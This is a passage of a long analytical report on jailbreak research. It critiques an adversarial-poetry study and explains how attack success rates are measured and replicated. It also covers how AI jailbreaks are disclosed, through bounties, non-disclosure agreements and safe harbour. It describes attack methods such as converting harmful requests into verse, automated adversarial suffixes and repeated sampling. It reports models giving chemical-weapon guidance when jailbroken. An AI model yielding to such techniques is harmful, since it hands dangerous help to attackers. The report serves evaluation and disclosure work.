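One of the two accusations in Gerard's title, the one about chatbots, is that the researchers used language models where they didn't need to. Queiroz similarly complains of circularity, since one model wrote the 1,200 verses and others judged the answers. Another reader of Schneier's blog gave a good defense of using a model to write the verses: if an automatic conversion that takes no poetic talent gets past the safeguards, almost anyone could do it, and that is worth knowing. This defense doesn't justify using models as judges, though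 the human labels help with that problem. Sorokoletova and colleagues went further in their study of a single model, reporting that people checked all the outputs.

The accusation of marketing is about DexAI, the company that Icaro Lab belongs to. DexAI describes itself, in words the first reader also quoted, as dedicated to "addressing pain points related to ethical AI systems". So the same organisation publishes evidence that AI systems are unsafe and offers help to companies worried about that. These roles nearly overlap in the later benchmark paper, where Galisai and colleagues write that probably no provider does well enough to guarantee compliance with the EU's robustness requirements.

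The authors' ties to Sapienza University provide some check on a company's enthusiasm, because academics have reputations to protect. But those ties also make the commercial interest easier to overlook. The OECD's summary calls the authors "researchers at Italy's Icaro Lab" and doesn't mention a company.

The preprint itself offers some evidence about whether the interest distorted the findings. Most of the slips make the attack look stronger, including the inflated Claude figure and the claim that no model escaped. Others make it look weaker, since "up to three times" badly understates the result and the count of resistant models is one too high. The authors also published results that contradict their title, such as the zero for GPT-5 nano. This looks more like haste than a sales campaign, although a group that wants attention would also be likely to rush.

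Gerard is right that readers should know who employs the authors. A motive is a reason to check a result, but it cannot prove the result wrong. However, outsiders can check only part of this result.

### The poems nobody can read

The authors withheld the poems and the converted prompts for security reasons and published only the harmless verse about the baker. Schneier disagreed, writing in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry* on his blog Schneier on Security, "They should release their data."

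Publishing working jailbreaks is dangerous, but withholding them makes this study much harder to check. A referee with the 20 poems could have tried the same requests in prose in an afternoon. Someone with the converted prompts could see whether each request kept its original meaning. If the conversion had made a request vaguer or milder, a model might answer it for that reason, and the comparison with prose would be unfair.

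Maple and colleagues also withhold their attack prompts and code from the public, but they keep the evidence so that authorised auditors and trusted researchers can examine it. A similar arrangement for the poems would meet much of Schneier's objection. Galisai and colleagues link to a public repository for their later benchmark, but its five styles do not include poetry.

### Follow-ups, but no outside replication

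Icaro Lab's *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* reported a 71.3% attack success rate across 26 models. It came out in January 2026, the same month as the latest revision of the poetry study, and the benchmark of 31 models followed in April. Together with the study of Qwen3-14B, these two might look like repeated confirmation of the same finding.

The overlap in authorship is a reason for more caution. Eight of the nine people who wrote the Qwen3-14B study also wrote the poetry study, as did seven of the eight who wrote the April benchmark. The Qwen3-14B result is still useful because it shows that the group could get much the same gap on a model outside the original 25. But a group that repeats its own work tends to repeat its own mistakes, for instance in how it converts the prompts or instructs the judges.

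The April preprint, like the first, contains inconsistencies. Galisai and colleagues report that MiniMax had the second-lowest attack success rate of any provider, but MiniMax is missing from their list of the 11 providers tested. They also report a higher success rate overall (55.75%) than for the rewritten prompts alone (55.14%), although including the much safer original prompts should have lowered the average.

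Nobody outside the group appears to have reproduced the poetry result. Queiroz called for independent replication in December 2025 but reported no experiments. The missing poems only partly excuse the lack of replication, because MLCommons has published a practice set of AILuminate prompts that another lab could turn into verse and compare with the original prose. This would test the general claim better than reusing the same poems, because it would show whether the effect depends on how Icaro Lab converted the prompts into verse.

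The commercial models in the study are now out of date. Google and OpenAI have released newer models, as described earlier, and so has Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 appear in *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026). If Google withdraws Gemini 2.5 Pro, nobody will be able to check whether it really failed on every poem. But anyone can download about half of the 25 models, including gpt-oss-120b and several of those that did worst on verse, and run exactly the same versions today.

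## How attack success rates are measured, and whether they replicate

Suppose another lab downloads gpt-oss-120b, turns the MLCommons prompts into verse itself, and gets unsafe answers to 15% of them, where Icaro Lab reported 9%. Whether this refutes Icaro Lab's result depends on how each lab arrived at its percentage.

An attack success rate depends on several decisions by the researchers. They choose the harmful requests, how many times to try each one, who or what judges the answers, and which definition of "unsafe" to use. If they allow several tries, they often count the request as a success when any try works. The result can mislead if there are too few requests, the judge makes mistakes, the attacker gets many tries, or the definition is too loose.

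### Too few prompts

An attack success rate measured on 20 prompts is uncertain, like the result of an opinion poll of 20 people. This uncertainty can be expressed as a confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result. The table shows 95% intervals for three observed rates, calculated with a standard formula, the Wilson interval.

| Number of prompts | Observed 0% | Observed 10% | Observed 100% |
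|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0–16% | 3–30% | 84–100% |
| 100 | 0–4% | 6–17% | 96–100% |
| 1,200 | 0–0.3% | 8–12% | 99.7–100% |

The 20 hand-written poems are too few to show that GPT-5 nano, at 0% unsafe answers, is safer than GPT-5, at 10%. The intervals for the two rates overlap heavily. If two equally safe models gave two unsafe answers between them, both would come from the same model almost half the time. By a standard test (Fisher's exact test), a model would have to give at least five unsafe answers out of 20 to be significantly worse than a model that gave none. With 1,200 prompts, a difference between 0% and 10% would be far too large to attribute to chance.

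More prompts help only if they differ from one another. Many jailbreak papers use AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) counted 24 that ask for bomb-making instructions. A model that refuses one of these will probably refuse most of the others, so they provide less information than 24 unrelated requests would. The interval also assumes that the prompts are a fair sample of some larger group. The 20 poems may have been hand-picked, and no formula can correct for that.

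### Mistakes by the judge

Two numbers describe how well a judge works. Its sensitivity is the share of unsafe answers that it labels unsafe, and its false-positive rate is the share of safe answers that it wrongly labels unsafe. The rate that researchers observe is then, on average:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 10% can raise or lower a model's measured attack success rate. If 5 answers in 100 are truly unsafe, the judge flags on average 4.5 of them and 9.5 of the 95 safe ones, so the model scores 14%, nearly triple the true rate. If 60 are unsafe, it flags 54 of them and 4 of the 40 safe ones, so the model scores 58%, slightly below the true rate. A perfectly safe model would score 10%, so these errors overstate the rate most for the safest models.

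If researchers know the judge's error rates, they can work backwards:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the observed 14%, this gives 4 ÷ 80, or 5%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, and show how to include uncertainty about the judge in the confidence interval. Researchers have to estimate the judge's error rates from answers that people have also labelled, which can take many labels. In one of the paper's examples, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 30% gives a raw score of 30%, and the corrected rate is zero. Even with unlimited test answers, narrowing the interval to less than ten percentage points would take about 200 human labels.

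A judge may also make different mistakes on different models. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give an example in which two models both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's answers. But the judge flags more of one model's answers as unsafe, both correctly and incorrectly, so that model scores 60% and the other scores 46%. The paper also cites a real case, in which a team found that its judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's ways of declining a request as a harmful answer, an error they rarely made with other models.

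All six authors work at Microsoft, which has an interest in how people read such tests, but anyone can check the arithmetic. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly advises researchers not to apply one correction to every model without justifying it, and warns that if two models score almost the same, even a small leftover bias can make the worse one look better.

Estimates of how often judges go wrong vary widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six automated judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. On the first set, which had 400 answers, the best judge, JADES, agreed with the human labels 92.3% of the time and had a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The team that built JADES had also compiled that set, but JADES also came first on the second set, which came from a rival team.

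The second set was harder. It contained 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, and people had labelled only 73 as successful jailbreaks. A judge based on the instructions from JailbreakBench, another benchmark, agreed with people on 85.5% of the 330 answers. The published figures imply that it flagged about 85 answers, about 30 of them wrongly, and missed about 18 real successes. These errors partly cancelled out, so its overall success rate of 26% was close to the human figure of 22%. A judge can therefore give a roughly accurate success rate while mislabelling many individual answers.

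*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is far more pessimistic. The researchers tested four open models with five methods, including simply asking, and obtained human labels for 6,642 answers. On a subset that was half harmful and half harmless, four well-known judges did only slightly better than chance on average.

Judges may still be useful on ordinary answers. The researchers had people label only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, because labelling thousands of obvious refusals would have used up their budget. That left out most of the easy cases. People considered only 1,437 of the flagged answers (22%) harmful. (The preprint gives the right counts but swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless.) A low figure is normal when real successes are rare. In the earlier example with a true rate of 5%, 9.5 of every 14 flagged answers were flagged wrongly.

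These mistakes can still change which attack looks best. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged answers that were truly harmful. Using several judges did not reliably fix the problem, because on some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. This is a reason to be cautious about a panel of three judge models, like the one in the poetry study, unless people also check its labels.

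### Repeated tries

Because a chatbot's answers are partly random, the same request can get a refusal one minute and an answer the next. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can keep trying, so it makes sense to measure success over many tries. But a success rate for 100 tries is not comparable with one for a single try.

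The judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, and the researchers count a request as a success if the judge flags any of 100 answers. A perfectly safe model would then have a measured attack success rate of 63%.

Chouldechova and colleagues found an unequal comparison of this kind in a well-known 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. Huang's team reported that a new attack on one of Meta's open Llama 2 models succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for an older attack. But the new attack was scored on the best of 392 answers to each request, and the older one on a single answer. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries.

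The Microsoft team also tested whether repeating requests would succeed without any attack. They sent 160 unaltered requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up, and 83% of the requests got at least one answer that counted as a success. An earlier study had tried 17 jailbreaks on the same model, allowing about 50 tries each. The best reached 88%, and most stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but some elaborate attacks may achieve little more than repeating an unaltered request.

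Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran a similar experiment on the same model at an ordinary randomness setting. None of 50 unaltered requests succeeded when sent once each. After 100 tries per request, their strictest judge counted at least one success for 50% of the requests, and one author's informal reading put the figure at about 42%. If every request had the same chance of success, about 0.7% per try would produce the 50%. Reports of 0% and 50% attack success on this model could therefore both be accurate, depending on the number of tries.

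Some requests are much easier than others, so it is risky to convert between the average success rate per try and the share of requests that succeed at least once in many tries. If every request has an independent 1% chance of success on each try, about 63% of requests will succeed at least once in a hundred tries. If one request in 100 always works and the rest never do, the average is still 1% per try, but only 1% of requests will succeed in a hundred tries. Readers need the results for each request to tell these cases apart.

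Trying an attack with different settings also gives it more chances to succeed. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested one attack on a small open model from Mistral, using 100 requests and 36 combinations of settings. The best combination succeeded on 81% of the requests, while the average across combinations was about 16%. For every request, the attack succeeded under at least one combination. With a different attack on the same model, the best of nine combinations succeeded on 69% of requests and the average was 39.7%, while 88% of requests succeeded under at least one of the nine.

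The best rate shows what a well-informed attacker can do with one set of settings, the average shows how typical that result is, and the combined rate shows how exposed the model is to someone who tries every setting. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal argue that papers should publish all three, which takes little extra work once the answers exist. But the combined rate gives the judge 36 chances to make a mistake on each request. At a false-positive rate of 1%, mistakes alone would raise a perfectly safe model's combined rate to 30%.

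### What counts as unsafe

Some researchers count an answer as unsafe if the model shows it is willing to help. Others count it only if it contains something a wrongdoer could use. Measuring willingness is a reasonable way to test whether safety training has worked, but it can greatly overstate the danger.

Unreliable success rates were already a problem in 2024, when many papers claimed rates close to 100%. Souly and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to reproduce a claim that a translation-based jailbreak worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. The original paper quoted the beginning of an answer that seemed to give bomb-making instructions. The Berkeley team ran the jailbreak, read the full answers and found that most were empty or incoherent.

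Five paid raters scored 1,361 answers, produced with 17 jailbreaks on four models, from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful). The simplest automated method, which counts any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success, scored answers 0.48 higher on average than the raters did. It also tended to rank the jailbreaks whose answers people scored lowest near the top. A judge based on GPT-4 scored answers 0.21 too high. The researchers suggest that jailbreaks often make the model less capable as well as more compliant, so it agrees to help but does the job badly.

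The StrongREJECT judge gives a refusal zero and scores other answers for how specific and convincing they are. For example, an answer rated 2 out of 5 for being specific and 3 out of 5 for being convincing scores 0.375, the average of those ratings after they are converted to 0.25 and 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. A method that looks only for refusals would give the same answer 1. In the designers' own test, StrongREJECT's scores were on average only 0.01 above the human ones. Mu later found that it agreed with people second best of the six judges on both sets of answers.

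The scoring method still has a large effect on measured success rates. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three small open models and scored the answers in three ways. Translation-based attacks had a success rate of 96.0% when the researchers looked only for refusal phrases, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. These attacks ranked highest under the first two methods and lowest under the third. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that in 31 the model had simply translated the request back into English.

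Neither method was always stricter, so readers cannot adjust for the difference in a consistent way. Another of the eight attacks scored 0% with the classifier and 37.3% with StrongREJECT's instructions. Without a full set of human labels, the researchers could not say which figure was more accurate.

Human labels also depend on how "harmful" is defined. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people were supposed to label an answer harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave wouldn't work. StrongREJECT might give such an answer a low score, and neither the score nor the human label would be a mistake.

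A high attack success rate is weak evidence about safety when the requests themselves are harmless or borderline, as they sometimes are. Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft looked through 160 supposedly forbidden requests from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had also reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. The Microsoft team thought that answering would clearly break OpenAI's rules for only one of the ten requests in that category. They considered seven borderline and two fine.

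### What happened when someone repeated 30 attacks

Although a rate can be inflated in many ways, published results mostly held up when repeated in the largest test among these studies. Fang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreak Foundry*, built a system of AI agents that reads a jailbreak paper, writes a program to carry out the attack and checks the program against the paper. They used it to rebuild 30 published attacks, 22 of them with help from the original authors' code. They tested each attack on the same model and benchmark as in the original paper, and with the same judge where they could.

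The reproduced rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. Individual differences ranged from 16 points lower (one attack fell from a published 72% to 56%) to 20 points higher (another rose from 68% to 88%). The average absolute difference was 5.7 points according to the preprint, or 5.9 after correcting three printed differences that do not match the rates beside them.

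Eighteen of the 30 reproduced rates were within five points of the published figure, and only six were more than ten points away. This is good agreement for such small tests. If two labs each sent 50 different prompts to a model with a true rate of 85%, chance alone would make their results differ by almost six points on average.

However, the researchers treated high and low results differently. When a reproduced rate fell more than ten points below the published rate, they had another AI agent look for the problem and try to fix it. They did this for six attacks, and the rates for five of them moved closer to the published ones. They had no comparable step for rates that came out too high, so the average difference is almost zero partly because of the procedure.

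The researchers also rebuilt five attacks both with and without the original code. The average success rate was 86.3% with the code and 66.5% without it, compared with 77.0% in the original papers. For one attack, the difference was almost 49 percentage points. A written description often omits details such as when to retry, so a failed replication that relies only on the paper is weak evidence that the authors exaggerated. Having the code does not guarantee an exact match either, since the average with it was above the published one.

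Fang and colleagues deliberately used each paper's own definition of success. This was the right way to test whether the published numbers were repeatable, but it cannot show whether those numbers measured anything dangerous. An attack that mostly produces useless answers can get the same high success rate twice if both teams count every answer that isn't a refusal as a success. The good agreement in *Jailbreak Foundry* therefore does not contradict the finding that many published rates were inflated.

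### Which comparisons are fair

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, attack success rates can be compared only if they describe the same kind of thing, such as success in a single try, and each measures it accurately. A comparison within one study is most likely to meet both conditions, because the researchers can use the same requests, number of tries and judge throughout.

Comparing an attack with the same requests in plain words can show how much the attack raises the success rate. The poetry study's benchmark comparison of verse with prose is set up properly, since both versions got one try and the same judges. If an attack gets 50 tries, the plain request should get 50 too. Otherwise nobody can tell how much of the increase comes from the attack and how much from repetition.

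Comparing two models within a study is fair if the difference between them is large relative to the sampling error and people have checked the judge's labels separately for each model. The result applies to the attacks tested, and other attacks may reverse it. When Fang and colleagues ran 30 attacks on ten models with the same requests and judge, the success rate against GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% to 94%, depending on the attack. The most resistant model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average rate of 9%, but one attack succeeded 82% of the time, so a lab that used only that attack would have judged the model much less resistant.

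Comparing the success rates of two attacks needs the same care, because the test setup can change which attack leads. On one model, Nguyen and colleagues first found that one attack led another by 64% to 32%. When they changed the number and arrangement of tries so that each attack could produce at most five answers per request, the second attack led by 66% to 16%. They recommend publishing results for several numbers of tries, so that readers can see whether the order changes.

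Attack success rates from separate papers are usually not comparable, even when both are reported honestly. One paper may report the best of 50 tries and another a single try, or one judge may look for refusals and another for usable instructions. Comparing the attacks requires running both under the same conditions, or rescoring the saved answers if the requests and the number of tries already match.

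One answer that a competent person confirms is dangerous shows that a model's safeguards can fail, whatever the attack success rate. Showing that the safeguards hold is much harder, because a model that gives no unsafe answers to 1,200 prompts, tried once each, could still have a true failure rate of 0.3% per try. If that rate applied to every request, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

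## Telling the company and telling the public

When someone gets a dangerous answer out of a chatbot and an expert confirms the danger, the finding could help the developer repair the model or help a criminal exploit it. Software security researchers have argued since at least the 1990s about whom to tell when they find a flaw, and when to tell them. People who test AI models adopted their vocabulary and most of their practices, but jailbreaks differ from software bugs in ways that make those practices hard to follow.

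### Private reports and public pressure

Coordinated disclosure in software security begins with a private report and ends with publication, usually with credit to the finder. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) describes how this became official policy. US civilian agencies must have a procedure for receiving such reports, as must medical device makers under Food and Drug Administration rules and software manufacturers under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. A private report also gives the finder some legal protection, because it shows good faith.

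A go-between helps when one flaw affects many products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this work since 1988. It accepts reports, warns the affected companies, agrees on an embargo with them and later publishes an advisory. Its standard deadline is 45 days, after which it normally publishes whether or not the companies have a fix.

The rival practice, full disclosure, is to publish all the details at once. Its supporters gathered in the 1990s on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Companies often ignored private reports because they had no incentive to fix flaws their customers didn't know about. Publication gave them that incentive and let customers switch off a vulnerable program without waiting for a fix, but it also gave the details to criminals. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, complained in 2001 of "information anarchy".

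Both sides had a point. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora et al., 2010) found that publishing a flaw made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Coordinated disclosure keeps much of that pressure by setting a deadline. Without a deadline, the company has little reason to hurry, which was the original complaint about secret reports.

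### Why a jailbreak is harder to report than a bug

A software bug usually sits in particular lines of code. An engineer can correct them, and anyone can then check that the attack no longer works. A jailbreak exploits behaviour that a model learned in training, so there is no faulty line to correct. The developer can retrain the model or add a filter that recognises the attack, but a slightly different wording may still get through.

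The finder can also lose the evidence. Most people use commercial models on the company's servers, where the company can change the model without announcing it. Cattell and colleagues point out that users often can't see which version they have. After a repair, users can't reproduce the problem. If the company then says the flaw was never serious, the finder's only evidence is saved logs and screenshots.

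What deserves a report is also less clear, because everyone expects models to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter, where a complaint about one missed email is nearly useless but an easy way to get any email past the filter is worth reporting. Some failures, surely including working instructions for a nerve agent, are unacceptable even once. Security organisations had trouble with such cases well before chatbots. When the firm Skylight Cyber found a way past Cylance's machine-learning malware detector in 2019, CERT/CC issued a note about it, but the flaw never got a number in the standard catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

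A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on its competitors' models, even though the companies share no code. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, calls universal jailbreaks "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A finder who tells only one company leaves the other companies' customers exposed.

Proof that an AI model is unsafe may itself be dangerous. A researcher can show that a software attack works by making it do something harmless, such as opening the calculator on the victim's screen. But to show that a jailbreak produces weapons instructions, the researcher needs the instructions, and every email that contains them is another copy. When the evidence is sexual images of children, even holding or submitting it may be a crime, as Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) warn in *FLARE-AI*. A patch makes a software attack useless on every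 updated machine, but a recipe for a toxin still works after the chatbot stops providing it.

### The 2023 attack from Carnegie Mellon

In July 2023 Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues posted *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, probably the best-known jailbreak preprint. Until then most jailbreaks were scripts written by hand. Zou's group wrote a program that searched for strings of characters that would make a model comply with many different harmful requests when added to them. The search needed access to a model's internals, so they ran it on open models. The resulting strings often worked on OpenAI's and Google's chatbots too, and occasionally on Anthropic's Claude 2.

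Before publishing, the researchers told OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, whose closed models they had attacked. They then released the method, the code, examples of the strings and their set of test requests, AdvBench. The companies blocked the strings in the paper, but Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told Wired that the group had thousands more, and nobody knew how to stop that kind of attack. The group had followed the first step of coordinated disclosure, but waiting for a complete fix would have taken years.

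They said they published in full because the method was simple, similar ones had already appeared in the research literature, and any determined team would find it. They added that handwritten jailbreaks were already circulating, so theirs did little extra harm for the time being, although the risks would grow as people used the models for more purposes.

The argument that others would find it anyway still looks fairly strong. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that one of them helped to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple, public techniques. If there are so many, hiding one protects people only a little, and fixing one doesn't help much either unless the fix also blocks similar ones. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think that jailbroken models may already be able to help with chemical or biological weapons, so a group facing the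 same choice now could no longer assume that publication is nearly harmless.

Full publication clearly benefited science because other labs could run the attack and criticise it. Berkeley researchers counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions in AdvBench, which they could do only because the list was public.

Zou, Kolter and their co-author Matt Fredrikson later founded Gray Swan AI, which sells protection for AI systems and runs contests in which people attack models for prizes. Kolter also joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute worked with Gray Swan on one contest and helped judge it, according to Professional Security. None of this counts against the 2023 result, which anyone with the code can test, but readers of the group's newer findings should know that some of the authors now have a product to sell.

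### Withholding prompts without blocking replication

A lab with a jailbreak for biological weapons can't reasonably publish everything, so readers have to take the result on trust, as they do with the poems that Icaro Lab withheld. *Jailbreak Foundry*, which rebuilt attacks without the original code, found that a verbal description may not be enough to replicate an attack.

This conflict is less severe than it looks, because only two or three competent outsiders need the prompts to replicate the work. A lab can release its material to vetted researchers, who say who they are and what they intend to do, and promise not to pass it on. MLCommons has a similar arrangement.

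If the authors vet requests for the withheld prompts, they can turn away their sharpest critics, and an unknown researcher at a minor university will find it harder to get access than a friend at a famous one. A single leak also defeats the purpose of vetting. A neutral body would make fairer decisions, but someone has to fund it. A small lab in a hurry could instead ask one outside group to run the prompts and publish its own count.

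A lab can also publish only some of its prompts. Models refuse many requests that would do little harm if answered, such as one for an insulting limerick about a neighbour. If a jailbreak works on those, the lab can release them for public testing and keep its weapons prompts private. Outsiders can then examine the technique, although their tests cannot show that the weapons answers were accurate.

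A lab can also prove later that it didn't alter what it withheld. On the day of publication, it posts a cryptographic hash of the withheld file, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing even one letter of a prompt would produce a different code, so an auditor who later sees the file can check in a minute whether it is the original. The hash doesn't show whether the lab chose its prompts fairly, but it is free and doesn't reveal them.

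### What a finder meets

In August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in its chatbots' responses, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Bug bounties for software flaws were already common. That month, Anthropic began testing an invitation-only bounty for universal jailbreaks.

A year later, reporting channels were still patchy. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products and found no public channel for reporting flaws of any kind at 96 of them (36%). Only 18% of the companies mentioned risks specific to AI.

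The researchers, all at the University of Edinburgh, sorted the companies into three groups. They called 46 proactive, because these companies said something about which AI flaws they wanted to hear about or where to send them. Another 115 were silent, meaning that they accepted reports but had not updated their policies for AI. The remaining 103 were restrictive: the 96 with no channel, plus seven that refused AI reports outright. (The counts don't quite fit together. The paper gives 48 companies that mention AI risks, but the 46 proactive companies and the seven refusers make 53. Either way it is about a fifth.)

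Even a company that actively supports AI security research may not accept reports of jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues put Google among the most active supporters, although it excluded jailbreaks. Policies in their study mentioned jailbreaks 11 times, and only three of those mentions put them in scope. Eleven is a small number, but the pattern fits the rest of the study. Companies nearly always accepted reports of flaws that exposed customers' data or let an attacker take over an account, but were much less willing to accept reports of harmful answers.

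The study is limited because a company that doesn't mention AI may still act on a report, as the makers of the programming tool Cursor have done. The policies it examined date from August 2025 or earlier, and several have changed since.

Rich Barton-Cooper's experience with xAI, now called SpaceXAI, shows that a company can have a channel for safety reports and still not give a substantive reply. The company's bounty programme excludes problems with models and directs people to an email address for safety reports. He received only an automated reply to the report he sent there in October 2025, which included screenshots of several very harmful answers, among them redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon.

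Nobody outside has confirmed how dangerous those answers were, and the company may have fixed the problem without telling him. But someone who reports a problem and hears nothing can't know whether to wait, try again or go public. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may explain such silences, since a company that records a danger creates evidence that it knew. They have no direct evidence that this happened at xAI, and a shortage of staff to handle reports would explain the silence equally well.

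### Google's reasons for saying no

Google has said it leaves jailbreaks out of its bounty because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, stopping jailbreaks completely may be impossible, and fixing such problems "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" (quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave). It wants people to use the reporting tools inside its products.

The point about sessions makes sense for ordinary security. If I trick a chatbot into being rude to me, I haven't broken into anyone else's account. It makes much less sense for weapons, where the victims would be people who have never used the chatbot. A complete fix is difficult, as the 2023 attack showed, and OpenAI has made a similar argument, but that is a reason not to promise one. A company can still block a particular technique, and it can do that sooner if someone describes it to them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add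 that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

They also tried the two tools that Google recommends. The thumbs-down button has a label for unsafe answers but produces no acknowledgement. The form for reporting illegal content carries a warning that the company may take no action. Both tools deal with a single answer and have no place to explain a method that produces hundreds.

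### The price of a bounty

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but require the finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), a page dated 16 March, offers accepted applicants a set of harmful questions about biology and free access to a model for testing. They earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers. Anthropic decides the amount using an unpublished grading scheme.

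Participants may say that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They need Anthropic's permission to disclose any jailbreak, even one the company has already fixed. They may not describe the classifiers (the filters they are attacking) or the models they tested. Anthropic may indefinitely use and publish whatever they submit.

OpenAI's biological bounty has similar terms, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote the key sentence: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." In March, OpenAI (2026) also opened a public bounty for safety problems that don't count as security flaws. Four months later, Barton-Cooper and Gleave still saw no safe way to report a weapons jailbreak to either company without joining a confidential programme.

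Anthropic is much less strict about other kinds of flaw. In summer 2026 it opened a channel for reporting jailbreaks that get hacking help from its model Claude Fable 5, alongside a draft scale for rating their severity. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use this channel without signing an agreement, but it pays nothing. The table compares the four arrangements.

| Channel | Who can report | Payment | What the finder may publish |
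|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Up to $35,000 | No jailbreak without consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Accepted applicants who sign an agreement | Bounty | No findings without consent |
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | The finding, once both sides agree on timing |
| Anthropic, ordinary security flaws | Anyone the programme's rules allow | Bounty | The finding, once both sides agree on timing |

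For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lets researchers report similar problems to other companies and promises that "we will never attempt to restrict such disclosures". The biological bounty contains no such promise. A participant who finds a jailbreak that also works on a competitor's model would apparently have to ask Anthropic before warning the competitor.

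Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. Anthropic aims to wait 30 days for serious flaws and 45 days for others before sharing details, or to publish after a patch. It gives researchers in its own biological programme no such date.

### The case for keeping quiet

The companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. If a participant posted a working biological jailbreak before the company fixed it, many people could use it within hours. Publishing the bounty's questions would show attackers what the company considers most dangerous and make the questions less useful as a test. Details of the classifiers would help people design new attacks. Some programmes also involve unreleased defences, including the one Anthropic announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

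Even after a company blocks an attack, there is a case for keeping it secret, because the filter may miss a similar attack that the published original would help people find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic is more open about hacking than about biology because of outside pressure, after the US government reportedly forced it to suspend Fable 5. They may be right, but the risks also differ. Software makers can patch a hole that a chatbot helped someone find, but nobody can immunize people against a new pathogen in 30 days.

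These reasons support secrecy about prompts, answers and defences. They don't explain why a researcher should need permission to say, a year later, that a universal jailbreak existed and that the company took three weeks to fix it. That information would embarrass the company but wouldn't help anyone carry out an attack. The reasons also don't justify withholding information from other developers. Anthropic itself argues in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers should tell one another about significant risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has an information-sharing agreement for its members, but outsiders cannot see how much they share.

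The agreements also bias what the public hears. A company can announce that its safeguards survived thousands of hours of testing, while testers who got past them can say only that they took part. The agreements may also deter some skilled testers, and if enough of them decline, the company learns less about its own model. Commenters on Hacker News criticised the terms of OpenAI's bounty for GPT-5.5, and one who was interested in the subject thought the agreement was a lot to ask.

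### Proposals for something better

The easiest proposal to adopt is safe harbour, a company's promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a March 2025 paper in which 34 authors asked for safe harbour and offered legal wording that companies could copy. According to Piao and colleagues, 67% of the policies that mention AI already have a clause of this kind, compared with 18% of the rest. However, these clauses usually protect testing within a programme's scope, so they may not cover jailbreaks if the programme excludes them. A promise not to sue also does little for a small lab if the company closes its account, so companies should also promise not to close accounts over good-faith testing.

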